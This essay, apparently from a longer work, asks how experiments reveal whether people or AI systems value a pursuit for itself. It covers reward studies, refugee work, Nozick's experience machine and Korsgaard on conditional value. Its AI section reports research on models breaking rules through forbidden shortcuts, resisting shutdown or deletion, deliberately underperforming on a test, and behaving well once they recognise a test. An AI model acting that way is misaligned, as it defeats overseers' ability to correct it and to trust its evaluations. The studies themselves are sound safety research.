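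Both groups kept working on the puzzle for part of the time. The students who had been paid went from 248 seconds in the first session to 199 in the last, while the others went from 214 to 242. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, but it suggested that paying people had made them enjoy the puzzle less.

Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) found a clearer effect in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*. They chose 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. An adult promised some of them a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. One or two weeks later, the pens were among the classroom toys, and no certificates were offered. The children who had been promised a certificate spent 8.6% of their time drawing,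 compared with 18.1% for those who had got a surprise and 16.7% for those who had got nothing.

The harm came from drawing in expectation of a certificate, since the children who received one as a surprise kept their interest. A learner who first met the other children after they were promised a certificate would have seen them lose interest when the certificates stopped, and might have concluded that they had never cared much for drawing, even though the experimenters had picked them because they liked it.

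The same could happen to Rosa if the council paid her to garden for a summer. Suppose the payments lowered the value of her enjoyment from 2 to 1. Once the payments stop, she gardens on 73% of days instead of 88%, and the learner underestimates how much she enjoyed gardening before them.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. Rewards for taking part reduced how much people later chose to do the activity by 0.40 standard deviations, and rewards for doing well reduced it by 0.28. With a difference of 0.40, about 66% of unrewarded people would spend more time on the activity than the average rewarded person. Praise increased how much people later chose to do the activity, and unexpected rewards made no significant difference.

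In *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) disputed the broader conclusion that rewards are generally harmful. They included dull tasks, for which rewards increased later interest. Deci and colleagues had excluded these tasks, reasoning that people had no interest in them to lose. But Cameron and colleagues also found that later interest fell when people expected a tangible reward for an interesting task regardless of how well they did it. This case matters most to a learner testing whether someone enjoys an activity.

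Rewards that people received whether or not they did the task had no significant effect in the 1999 analysis either. That is encouraging for free supply, because the neighbour gives Rosa pumpkins whether or not she gardens. Paying her per pumpkin would be riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites some evidence that young children help less readily after an experimenter rewards them for helping.

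The free-choice test can also overstate how much people value a task for itself. Ryan, Koestner and Deci (1991), in *Ego-Involved Persistence*, studied people who believed that a task tested their ability and had not heard that they had done well. The time these people spent on the task in the free period was a poor guide to how much they enjoyed it. Some may have carried on to prove to themselves that they could do it, a motive that could remain after the experimenter left the room.

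### Working without the pay

Lottery winners who stay in their jobs may still need money, so their choice doesn't show whether they value work for itself. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated work from pay more cleanly by randomly dividing 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, aged 18 to 45, into three groups. One group received paid work as surveyors, another received the same amount of money each week without working, and a control group received neither. These refugees cannot legally hold formal jobs, and restrictions on movement keep many of them from finding informal work nearby.

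Employment improved psychosocial well-being substantially more than the cash did. In the 2021 version of Hussam and colleagues' paper, the cash alone brought no improvement, although each weekly payment was more than twice the recipients' initial savings. The benefits of work appeared mainly among men.

The comparison shows that the job gave people something besides income, but it doesn't show that they wanted the job, since people can benefit from things they don't want, such as an unwelcome medical treatment. Hussam and colleagues therefore also offered to let the workers continue temporarily without pay, and 66% were willing to. Removing the pay avoids having to decide how much money is enough, because even someone who badly needs money can't be doing unpaid work for the wages.

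Some workers could have hoped that the unpaid period would lead to another paid one. Others may have wanted company, respect or a reason to leave the shelter. The alternative matters too, as it did when Rosa had to choose between gardening and resting. If the only other option is to sit in a crowded camp with nothing to do, a person may take unpaid work to escape boredom and would happily swap it for a football match.

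To test whether being occupied explains the workers' benefit, experimenters could give another group the same money and an organised activity that is not work, such as a sport or a class. If the workers still felt better than this group, being occupied would not explain the whole benefit. The sense of being useful would be harder to remove. The experimenters could tell people that nobody would use the survey results, but that would change the job itself.

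### Keeping the right to decide

People often dislike handing a decision to somebody else, usually for the practical reason that deciding for themselves lets them choose what suits them. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) tests whether people would still pay to keep the decision if that practical advantage were taken out of the calculation.

In their experiment, one participant, the principal, began with the right to choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it. More effort raised the chance of success but cost money. The principal could instead let another participant, the agent, make these choices, provided the agent put in at least a minimum effort that the principal set in advance. The agent did not see this minimum, so the principal could not make the agent work harder by raising it.

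At her minimum for handing over the decision, a principal should be just as happy to hand it over as to keep it. Each option amounts to a gamble with known chances and payoffs. Later in the experiment, the principals valued these same gambles when no decision came with them. Suppose a principal values the gamble from keeping control at 100 points and the gamble from handing over at her minimum at 117. She treated the two options as equal when keeping control also gave her the right to decide, so she must have valued that right at 17 points.

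This was close to the average result. On average, the principals gave up control only for a gamble worth about 17% more, and most of them placed a positive value on the decision right. Because the gambles were priced separately, the money that control could bring does not explain the difference.

The calculation depends on people setting the minimum carefully. Someone who treats it as the opening bid in a negotiation may set it too high and seem to love control. A principal might also feel luckier when she makes the choice herself, although the odds are the same. She would then want to decide because she wrongly believes it will help her win.

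Researchers also disagree about what the principals value. They could enjoy making a choice, enjoy having power over the other person's payoff, or dislike having someone else interfere with their own. Neri and Rommeswinkel separated these possibilities in *Freedom, Power and Interference*, and found that the dislike of interference explained more than the other two. A learner who labels the end "control" may therefore make a wrong prediction. Someone who only dislikes interference might not mind much if a coin decided, while someone who enjoys choosing would still want to make the choice themselves.

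### Paying for useless news

The gerbils that worked for hidden food may have wanted information because it could help them find food later. Experiments with people can rule out this motive by offering information that comes too late to change anything.

*Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) reports two such experiments with 80 people in all. Participants entered lotteries and could pay to learn the outcome early. The experimenters had cut the link from this information (X) to a better choice (G), because participants had no decision to make with it and could not use it to change their chances of winning. Many people paid anyway, and sometimes gave up a considerable part of what they stood to win.

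This is good evidence that people want information for more than its practical use. But Bennett and colleagues explained the payments with a model in which people dislike remaining uncertain for a long time, so they pay for early news to end the suspense. An experimenter could test this by shortening the wait. If the result will appear in two seconds anyway, someone who pays to end the suspense should pay very little, while someone who likes knowing early for another reason might still pay.

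Later work suggests that the content of the news also matters. In *Valuation of Knowledge and Ignorance in Mesolimbic Reward Circuitry*, Charpentier, Bromberg-Martin and Sharot (2018) found that people wanted advance information more when they expected it to be good. If people wanted only the knowledge itself, likely losers should have been about as curious as likely winners. Some people may want early news of a win so that they can enjoy looking forward to the money.

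Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) avoided this motive by using magic tricks, whose secrets bring no prize to look forward to. In *Shared Striatal Activity in Decisions to Satisfy Curiosity and Hunger at the Risk of Electric Shocks*, people watched a trick and then decided whether to risk an electric shock for a chance to learn how it worked. The more curious they were, the more willing they were to take the risk. Knowing the secret could still be useful for impressing friends, and not knowing it can bother people as much as not knowing the outcome of a lottery, so curiosity may again be partly a wish to end an unpleasant feeling.

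### How well the designs exclude other purposes

Money is much easier to remove than a feeling. An experimenter can stop a wage completely, or find out what a gamble is worth to someone and subtract it, but has no way to hand out exactly as much relief from guilt as helping would have brought. The experiments on work, decisions and information therefore rule out their main rival explanation more firmly than any single experiment on helping does:

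| Pursuit | Purpose the experimenters removed | Purposes that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | Relief, approval, freedom from guilt, pride, better mood, shared joy, in separate experiments | Several of these together, fear of God, following a norm |
| Puzzles and drawing | Payment or a prize | Proving one's ability |
| Work in the camp | Wages | Company, respect, escape from boredom, hope of a paid job |
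| Keeping a decision | The money it could bring | Avoiding interference, feeling luckier |
| Early news | Better choices and better odds | Ending suspense, looking forward to a win |

The helping experiments are also stronger because they test many more alternative explanations. Batson's critics kept suggesting selfish purposes, and each suggestion led to a new test. Research on the value of work has had fewer tests of this kind, and the refugees behind the 66% figure could have had many different reasons.

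The designs also differ in how precisely they measure the value that remains. A refugee who agrees to work for nothing shows that the job is worth more to them than their alternative, but not how much more. The experiments on decisions and information used prices, which can show a small remaining value as well as a large one. Batson's group could have learned more by offering the students watching Elaine the chance to stop her shocks by paying different amounts of their own money. If students would pay less when they were free to leave, the difference would have shown how much of their help was for their own relief, even among those who would have helped either way.

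## What do such tests show about trained AI systems?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to collect reward. The engineer who trains it writes the reward function and can look it up, but the trained system may pursue something else. If a coin always lay in the same place during training, the system could have learned to seek either the coin or the place, and its behaviour in training would look the same either way. To find out which, researchers treat the system as the demonstrator and change its environment. They can rearrange a simulated maze however they like and run the same system through it thousands of times.

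### Keys without chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a maze game with keys and chests. Each chest took one key to open, and the agent earned reward only for opening chests, so keys were purely a means. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, which made every key worth having. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. This removed the link between those extra keys and reward, as the inspector did with Rosa's pumpkins.

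The agent made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the game doing this while chests stayed shut. The detours reduced its reward because later rewards counted for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, a 20-step detour for a useless key makes the next chest worth about 18% less.

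Langosco and colleagues say the agent had learned to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. This worked well in training, where chests were so common that an agent with keys could easily find one to open. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game to compare an agent that values keys for themselves with one that values only chests. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two do nearly the same. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys usually makes long detours, so only mazes of this kind can reveal the difference.

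### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Running right had been a means of getting the coin, and the agent kept doing it when it no longer served that purpose.

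An agent that always runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so the experimenter needs to know how often this happens. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than because it was interested in coins.

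Ward and colleagues apply their test of intention to these agents by placing the coin directly in front of each one, which guarantees that it can have the coin without running to the end. The agent with standard training still runs right, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for doing so. An agent trained with coins in many positions stops heading for the end when the coin is in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a complete test would also have to guarantee the coin together with every combination of other outcomes, which is not feasible.

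The first agent might have been running towards the wall instead of just to the right, so Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. But the system also contained a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation and guides the training of the network that chooses the actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no clear difference to them. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so a researcher's conclusion about what the system valued would depend on which network they examined.

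### A policy that cannot adapt

These agents had stopped learning before the test. The key-collecting agent had never encountered a useless key in training, so it had no chance to learn when to leave one behind. It may have valued keys, or been following a rule that used to work, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever.

A frozen policy cannot adapt, as Kenton and colleagues point out, so a test of what the training was directed at has to change the environment before training. Langosco and colleagues did this with CoinRun. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents were much better at going for the coin in the test. Rohin Shah and colleagues report in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

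The training process thus responded to where the coin was, but the agent from the original training did not. Someone deciding whether to use that agent still has to worry about how it will behave without further training.

### Guaranteeing an outcome in a conversation

A language model's weights are usually frozen too, but the model can respond when someone describes a change to it. Ward and colleagues therefore tried their test on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, with a warning about allergies. The model had apparently given its first answer partly to get the user to seek help.

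In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", which the user would do only after saying "monkey". The model steered the conversation towards monkeys and, once the user had said "monkey", moved on to bananas. Both words count as intended, like the beans and the coffee in the robot example, but the switch to bananas shows that "monkey" was only a means.

In one test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that the model had translated the text in order to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The extra sentence named the explosive, so the model may only then have recognised what the text was about, or it may have given more weight to avoiding harm. The sentence was supposed to guarantee only that the user would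 know how to make the explosive, but under either explanation it also changed how the model treated the request.

### When a shortcut stops being useful

Safety researchers particularly want to know whether AI systems will resist shutdown or acquire resources as a means to other goals. The usual argument that they will resist shutdown is that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that an agent can have several goals and will not necessarily pursue survival just because it helps with one of them. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular system does.

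In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models seven office-style computing tasks, such as keeping a service within its budget. Each task came in eight versions and had an official procedure and a shortcut, which in most versions would help to finish the job but broke the rules. Some shortcuts involved taking resources or interfering with a scheduled shutdown. Each model attempted every version three times, and the models used the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%).

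Comparing versions that differ in one respect shows what the shortcuts were for. There were 210 runs of each version, and most of the counts below follow from the percentage differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report:

| Change | Runs with the shortcut before | Runs with the shortcut after |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted shortcut becomes useless | 17 | 1 |
| The official route is blocked | 4 | 37 |
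| The shortcut becomes permitted | 4 | 17 |
| The rules become vague | 4 | 14 |
| Success becomes critical | 4 | 4 |

When the shortcut was made useless, the models' use of it fell by 7.6 percentage points. They had permission to use it in both versions, so a change in the rules cannot explain the drop. If they had valued the extra resources or the longer running time for their own sake, they should have kept taking them. They almost never did, so the shortcuts seem to have been a means of finishing the task.

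Blocking the official route raised the number of runs that used the forbidden shortcut from 4 to 37, while telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In 74 of the 83 cases where an audit of the records confirmed that a model took a shortcut for the task, the model had tried the official route first. As with Rosa after the council locked her garden, what the models did next showed what they were pursuing. In most of the blocked runs (173 of 210), however, they did not use the shortcut.

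The models differed widely. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used a shortcut. In a follow-up on three tasks, the Gemini models used one in 13 of 18 blocked runs. When the researchers let them finish by reporting the obstacle, this fell to 4 of 18, as we would expect if they were only seeking an accepted way to complete the task. But a simple reminder to report obstacles and not break the rules also reduced it to 4, so the new way to finish may not have caused the drop.

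A much larger study found that models were less sensitive to whether an act would be useful. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected 628,653 responses from 23 models in 11 scenarios, each offering a chance to do something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message. They varied 12 features of the scenarios independently. Whether the act would achieve its purpose had a small effect on how often models did it, while a stated goal or a conflict between the model's goal and people's had a large one. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive the models' misbehaviour.

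The two results may be compatible. Järviniemi and colleagues think they often signalled the act's usefulness too subtly, whereas they described conflicts and threats over several paragraphs. A model that missed the signal would be like Rosa when she never saw the pumpkins at the back door. In the office tasks, the drop from 17 runs to 1 is large, but it rests on few cases, and most of the shortcuts came from two models. A different set of tasks might give a smaller drop.

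### Announcing the final round

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested whether models avoid shutdown only because it would stop them from achieving something. They asked eight models to pick 1, 2 or 3 in a game and earn that many points. Picking 3 also brought a penalty with a severity from 0 to 10, such as shutdown, human oversight, reduced computing power or a risk of deletion. Many models gave up points to avoid some of the penalties.

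A model might do this so that it can keep earning points in later rounds. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore added a sentence saying that this was the final round. If later points were the model's only reason to avoid a penalty, it should now pick 3.

| Model | Effect of announcing the final round |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Almost none, with slightly stronger avoidance of deletion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Picked 3 less often |
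| Claude Opus 4.1 | Still avoided only deletion, from about the same level of risk |
| GPT-4o | Avoided reduced computing power less and oversight more |
| GPT-5 | No longer responded significantly to lost capabilities, but still did to deletion and shutdown |

The other three models had not responded significantly to any penalty in the original game. Mikaelson and colleagues take the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and the Claude models as strong evidence against a purely instrumental explanation, and the results for GPT-5 as partial support for it. They suggest that different penalties trigger separate responses, some perhaps left over from safety training, and that the models lack a unified set of preferences.

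The support from GPT-5 is weaker than it looks. The researchers collected 50 answers at each severity in the original game but only 10 in the final round. The measured strength of GPT-5's response to lost capabilities fell only from 0.20 to 0.16. Even if it had stayed at 0.20, the smaller sample would probably have left the result just short of statistical significance.

Avoiding deletion in the final round also doesn't show that a model values survival for itself. The original instructions never mentioned later rounds, so the model may never have been avoiding deletion to earn points in them. Even if it was, the announcement removed only that reason. A model that was trying to be useful to people would still need to exist after the game, just as Rosa might want pumpkins for the windowsill after the canteen had opened. A better test would also guarantee that an equally good model would take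 over all of the model's work.

### Misread instructions, role-play and tests

A model may also have misunderstood what people wanted it to do. In an experiment by Palisade Research, models interfered with a shutdown that would have stopped them from finishing a task. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* that the instructions did not make clear whether the task or the shutdown took priority. When researchers told the models that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared, even if the models learned that they would be wiped and replaced.

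Kroiz and colleagues found the same problem in a test of deliberate underperformance. The models read a document saying that if they scored above 50% in arithmetic, they would not be deployed and would lose some of their abilities. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6%. R1's written reasoning often quoted a line saying that the test would determine whether it could be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted a low score, so R1 may have been trying to comply rather than protect itself. After the researchers removed that line and made the intent clearer, the rates fell to 4.2% and 0%.

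They conclude that confusion fully explained the low scores. But they had also moved the warning to a less prominent place, with a note that models were not meant to see it, so the models may have paid less attention to the threat. Changing the line and moving the warning in separate tests would show how much each contributed.

They recommend five features for such experiments:

- The behaviour should have several plausible causes.
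- It should not be what the model's training would lead anyone to expect.
- The instructions should have only one reasonable interpretation.
- Nothing in the scenario should suggest the bad action or supply an excuse for it.
- The situation should be realistic, and the model should not recognise it as a test.

Realism matters partly because language models can play characters. A model that picks 2 to avoid deletion in an imaginary game may be answering as an AI in a story would. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) is similarly cautious and does not infer a motive when the model chooses to keep running in invented shutdown scenarios.

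A model that recognises a test may behave well to pass it, in which case its good behaviour is also a means. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such awareness in only 11 of their 1,680 records, and the model avoided the shortcut in 10 of those. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that violating the policy would mean failing an alignment test. Models may suspect a test without mentioning it, so the true number could be higher.

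Changing the environment can also change how much a model suspects it is being tested. In Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments, the Claude 4.5 models often remarked that they were being tested. How often they did so depended on whether the forbidden act would work, about as much as it depended on threats and conflicts. If a model behaves better once a shortcut has become useless, it may have lost its reason to take the shortcut, or the odd new situation may have made it suspicious. Experimenters should therefore measure awareness of testing separately in each version of the environment.

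Järviniemi and colleagues also warn about how researchers find the behaviour. Misbehaviour was so rare in their early scenarios that they had to revise the scenarios until it appeared. Suppose a researcher rewrites a shutdown threat 50 times until one version makes a model misbehave, then removes the threat and sees the misbehaviour stop. The model may have been reacting to a quirk of the wording rather than to the threat, in which case almost any edit would have stopped the misbehaviour. To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tried their revisions on random combinations of features and models. A researcher can also make an irrelevant edit of similar size and check that the misbehaviour continues.

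### Can behaviour settle what the goal is?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that even well-designed experiments can measure goals objectively. A mouse heading for cheese, for example, could be after that piece of cheese, any cheese, one of the ingredients or an end to hunger. Researchers can always make a goal more specific by adding another condition, and the observed behaviour may fit both versions. The goal they attribute to the mouse then depends partly on which goals they compared and how they modelled the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measurements describe how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

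In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 tests, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Nothing in its training had required it to choose between colour and shape. We could describe its goal all along as yellow things, though a test with a yellow wall or an orange gem might make even that description look wrong.

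Still, when two proposed goals predict different behaviour, an experimenter can build a situation that separates them, as the permeable wall did for running right and reaching the wall. If they predict the same behaviour in every situation the system could face, the difference doesn't matter for predicting what the system will do. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goals can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions. They also propose watching systems in realistic simulations under varying constraints and looking for features such as persistence, which is close to the method they criticise.

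Some of what these experiments measure also depends less on how the observer describes the goal. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not there to block the pipe. A system that changes its policy when its actions start to have different effects is responding to those effects, and an experimenter can check this without deciding whether the mouse wants cheese in general or only cheddar.

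## If a pursuit survives every change, is it valued for itself?

Suppose Rosa keeps gardening after the canteen opens and the neighbour starts delivering pumpkins, and looks for another plot when the council locks her garden. The learner would like to conclude that gardening is an end for her. Its argument is:

1. The changes removed every further purpose that gardening served.
2. Rosa knew about the changes and believed in them.
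3. Nothing else explains why she carried on, such as habit or a want that the changes themselves created.
4. So gardening was an end for her all along.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, because someone who does a thing on purpose does it either for itself or for something else. But an experimenter can remove only the purposes they have thought of. Suppose the learner starts with a 30% probability that Rosa gardens for its own sake, 60% that she gardens for a purpose it has thought of, and 10% that she gardens for one it hasn't. It removes every purpose it has thought of, and she continues. The 60% shrinks towards zero, the probability that she gardens for its own sake rises towards 75%, and the probability of an unknown purpose rises towards 25%. Repeating the same changes won't distinguish between these two explanations, so the learner has to think of new purposes to test,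 or ask her.

The learner might also make the reverse argument, that if Rosa stops gardening, she valued it only as a means. This requires the further assumption that people keep pursuing their ends whatever the circumstances. Philosophers have described cases that challenge both arguments.

### The climber who refuses a helicopter

A mountaineer wants to reach the summit of a high peak. A company offers to fly her there for free, but she refuses and sets out on foot. She could have reached the summit without climbing, so the argument implies that she values climbing for itself.

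Yet she may hate most of the climb. In *Because It Is There*, Loewenstein (1999) used mountaineers' accounts of cold, fear and exhaustion to question the idea that people act only for pleasant experiences. He suggested that climbers also want to master a skill, finish what they started, prove something to themselves and find meaning. If the mountaineer wants to have reached the top by climbing, the helicopter can't give her that, just as the canteen couldn't give Rosa food she had grown herself.

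A defender of the test can reply that it worked, because it showed that she wanted more than to stand on the summit. The mistake was to describe X as "being on the summit". Suppose that climbing is worth −4 to her, reaching the summit on foot 10, and reaching it by air 1. The climb is then worth 6 in total and the flight 1. A learner that records only her location treats both arrivals as the same state. If its reward for being on the summit is set to 1, the value of arriving by air, it will account for her choice by assigning climbing itself a reward of 5.

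That learner will predict that she would enjoy the climb even with the summit closed. She would actually stay at home, because the climb alone is worth −4, so closing the summit would expose the learner's mistake.

The example also shows how a pursuit can survive every change that supplies its result by other means, without being valued apart from that result. Climbing is part of the achievement of having climbed the mountain, not a cause of it, so no change could supply the achievement without the climb. The learner can only check whether she wants the climb or the summit on its own, and here she has little interest in the summit without the climb and none in the climb without the summit.

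Other climbers care less about the top. In 1985 Voytek Kurtyka and Robert Schauer climbed the 2,500-metre "Shining Wall" of Gasherbrum IV, but a storm stopped them short of the summit. Many mountaineers still regard their ascent as one of the greatest climbs of the century. In 1971 the philosopher Arne Naess and two companions went to Tseringma, a sacred mountain in Nepal, having already decided to turn back 1,000 metres below the top.

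An experimenter could test what a climber wants by offering her help in small steps: bottled oxygen, ropes that someone else has fixed, then a flight to a high camp. The offers she refuses show which parts of the climb matter to her. Danger may be one of them. *A Plea for Risk* argues that the risks of mountaineering are part of what can justify it, so a safe route might not give her what she wants.

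A learner's description can be too detailed. If it includes everything the climber did on the way up, the learner can explain any choice as a desire to arrive in exactly that way. With three options at each of ten stages, there are 59,049 possible ways up, and the learner could give each its own reward. The learner should add a detail only if that detail predicts a further choice that the learner can check.

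Free supply can also make someone stop doing what they love. In *The Grasshopper*, the philosopher Bernard Suits imagines Edmund Hillary preparing to climb a mountain, then learning that a helicopter can land on top. Hillary cancels the expedition, but then looks for a mountain that no machine can reach and climbs it. The helicopter had spoiled the challenge, just as printing the answers beside a crossword spoils the puzzle. If we looked only at the cancellation, the rule used for Rosa's free pumpkins would imply that climbing was only a means for him, but the best evidence of what he wanted is what he did afterward.

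### Supplying the feeling of success

Perhaps the climber refuses the helicopter because only a real climb will make her happy. Philosophy Now's *What's the Value of Mountaineering* describes this hedonist explanation, in which climbing is a means to happiness and climbers accept its risks and costs for the enjoyment. To test this explanation, an experimenter would have to provide the enjoyment without the climb.

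Robert Nozick imagined such a supply in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His experience machine stimulates the brain of a person floating in a tank, who then believes they are really writing a great novel or making a friend. It could give our mountaineer the cold, the view and the pride of reaching the top. If she would still rather climb the mountain, she wants something besides the experience. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, partly because we want to do certain things and not just feel as if we had done them.

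He also imagined a result machine, which would produce in the real world any result a person could have produced. The two machines test for different purposes. A novelist could use the result machine to get a masterpiece without writing it, whereas the experience machine would give her only the feeling of having written one. If she turns down both, she probably wants to write the book herself.

A person's refusal to enter the machine is weaker evidence that she values a pursuit for itself if she distrusts the machine, worries about her family or just prefers the life she is used to. Researchers can remove the last reason by asking people to imagine that they are already in the machine and can leave. When Felipe De Brigard did this in a study published in 2010, many people chose to stay, so attachment to one's present life may explain some of the refusals in Nozick's version. To address the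 other two reasons, a defender of the test could describe a machine that runs for only an afternoon and has a good safety record, although the choices in all these versions are still imaginary.

### Things people value on a condition

The learner can also draw the wrong conclusion when a pursuit stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) lists "in itself" and "for its own sake" among the phrases philosophers use for intrinsic value, as though they meant the same thing. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) argued that they don't. She separated the question of whether a thing is an end or a means from the question of whether it has its value in itself or only because of something outside it. Langton (2007) recounts Korsgaard's complaint that ignoring this distinction confused moral philosophy.

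Whether something is valued as an end can therefore depend on a condition. Korsgaard's examples include mink coats, handsome china and enamelled frying pans. People may want these things partly for their own sakes, but only as long as the things are useful.

Suppose Rosa owns such a pan. Cooking with it is worth 5 to her, and having this particular pan is worth another 2 as long as she can cook with it. She then moves to a house where the hob can't heat it. The pan's value falls from 7 to 0, as it would if she had valued it at 7 purely as a tool. If she gives it away, the learner may wrongly conclude that it was only a means.

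A better test is to keep the pan usable and offer to exchange it for a plain one that cooks equally well. Cooking is now worth 5 whichever pan Rosa has, so only the other 2 can affect her decision. Someone who just wanted a tool would exchange the pan for a tiny payment, but Rosa would want at least 2.

Pleasure can be a condition too. According to Korsgaard, confusing the two distinctions leads people to think that anything good only when it is pleasant must be a mere means to pleasure. Suppose Rosa hurts her back and stops gardening because it is no longer pleasant. The learner could offer her an evening at the cinema that is as pleasant as gardening used to be. If pleasure was her purpose, that should satisfy her. If she builds raised beds so that she can garden without pain, she probably values gardening for itself, on the condition that it doesn't hurt.

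In *Rethinking intrinsic value*, Kagan (1998) argues that a thing's value as an end may depend partly on its relations to other things, and even on its usefulness. One of his examples is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. A curator would not exchange it for a pen that writes better, but she would lose interest if she learned that Lincoln had used a different one. Her interest depends on the pen's history, but that doesn't make the pen a means to something else.

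Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, give the similar case of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. One might object that an admirer wants the dress only as a means of feeling connected to Diana. They reply that a wish for connection may explain how the admirer came to value the dress, even if she now values it for itself. The learner could check by offering the admirer a closer connection, such as a private letter from Diana, in exchange for the dress. If she accepts, that supports the objection, although she might accept because she values the letter more for its own sake.

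The philosopher Monroe Beardsley used a test much like free supply to argue that a rare stamp is not valuable for its own sake. The Post Office could take away the stamp's value by printing a few hundred million more copies, without altering the stamp itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that Beardsley assumes a thing valued for its own sake must owe its value to what it is like in itself. A collector could value the stamp for its own sake because it is rare.

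The new copies would also destroy the stamp's resale price, so a learner that watched the collector lose interest couldn't tell whether he loved rare stamps or wanted money. The learner could first make the stamp impossible to sell but leave it rare. If he still treasures it, and loses interest only when the copies appear, money was not his reason. He might still have wanted to impress other collectors, so the learner should also test whether he would keep a rare stamp that he could never show anyone.

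Not all philosophers accept these examples. *Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016) discusses an argument by Miles Tucker that standard accounts of value as an end can't accommodate Lincoln's pen. Even if Tucker is right, the learner still needs to predict that the curator will refuse a perfect replica, because it is studying what she values. She can value the pen for its own sake whether or not doing so is warranted.

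### From things to states

To put "she values the dress" into a reward function, a learner must first translate it into a statement about states. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out several possible translations. She might value the dress's existence, or its continued existence now that it exists, or she might only think it bad for someone to destroy it deliberately. These values lead to different behaviour. An admirer who cares about the dress's continued existence will try to save it from a fire, while one who objects only to deliberate destruction may do no more than refuse to cut it up.

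They also doubt that any such translation captures what valuing a thing is. In their view, the dress's existence matters because the dress does, and the right response to a valuable thing may be to cherish or respect it rather than to bring something about. They quote Elizabeth Anderson's example of someone who loves a gravely ill man and hopes he will die quickly. A learner that measured love by efforts to keep him alive would wrongly conclude that this person doesn't love him. A defender of the test can suggest another change, making the illness curable. If the person then does everything possible to get him treated, the earlier hope for a quick death didn't show indifference.

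### Imagining a thing alone

G. E. Moore's test for intrinsic value was more drastic than any of these. He imagined a thing existing entirely by itself and considered whether its existence would be good. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he compared two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and one ugly, and judged it better for the beautiful one to exist.

Moore's test removes all of a thing's relations to other things at once. In an otherwise empty universe, Lincoln never signed anything with the pen and nobody can cook with the frying pan. Both would probably fail the test, even if people value them for their own sakes in our world. Changing one relation at a time can remove the pen's use for writing while keeping its history.

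Moore also held that the same thing cannot have intrinsic value in some circumstances and lack it in others. If every end had to have this kind of value, Rosa's loss of interest in her pan when she moved house would show that it had never been an end. A learner that always treats stopping as proof that a pursuit was only a means is in effect relying on Moore's view.

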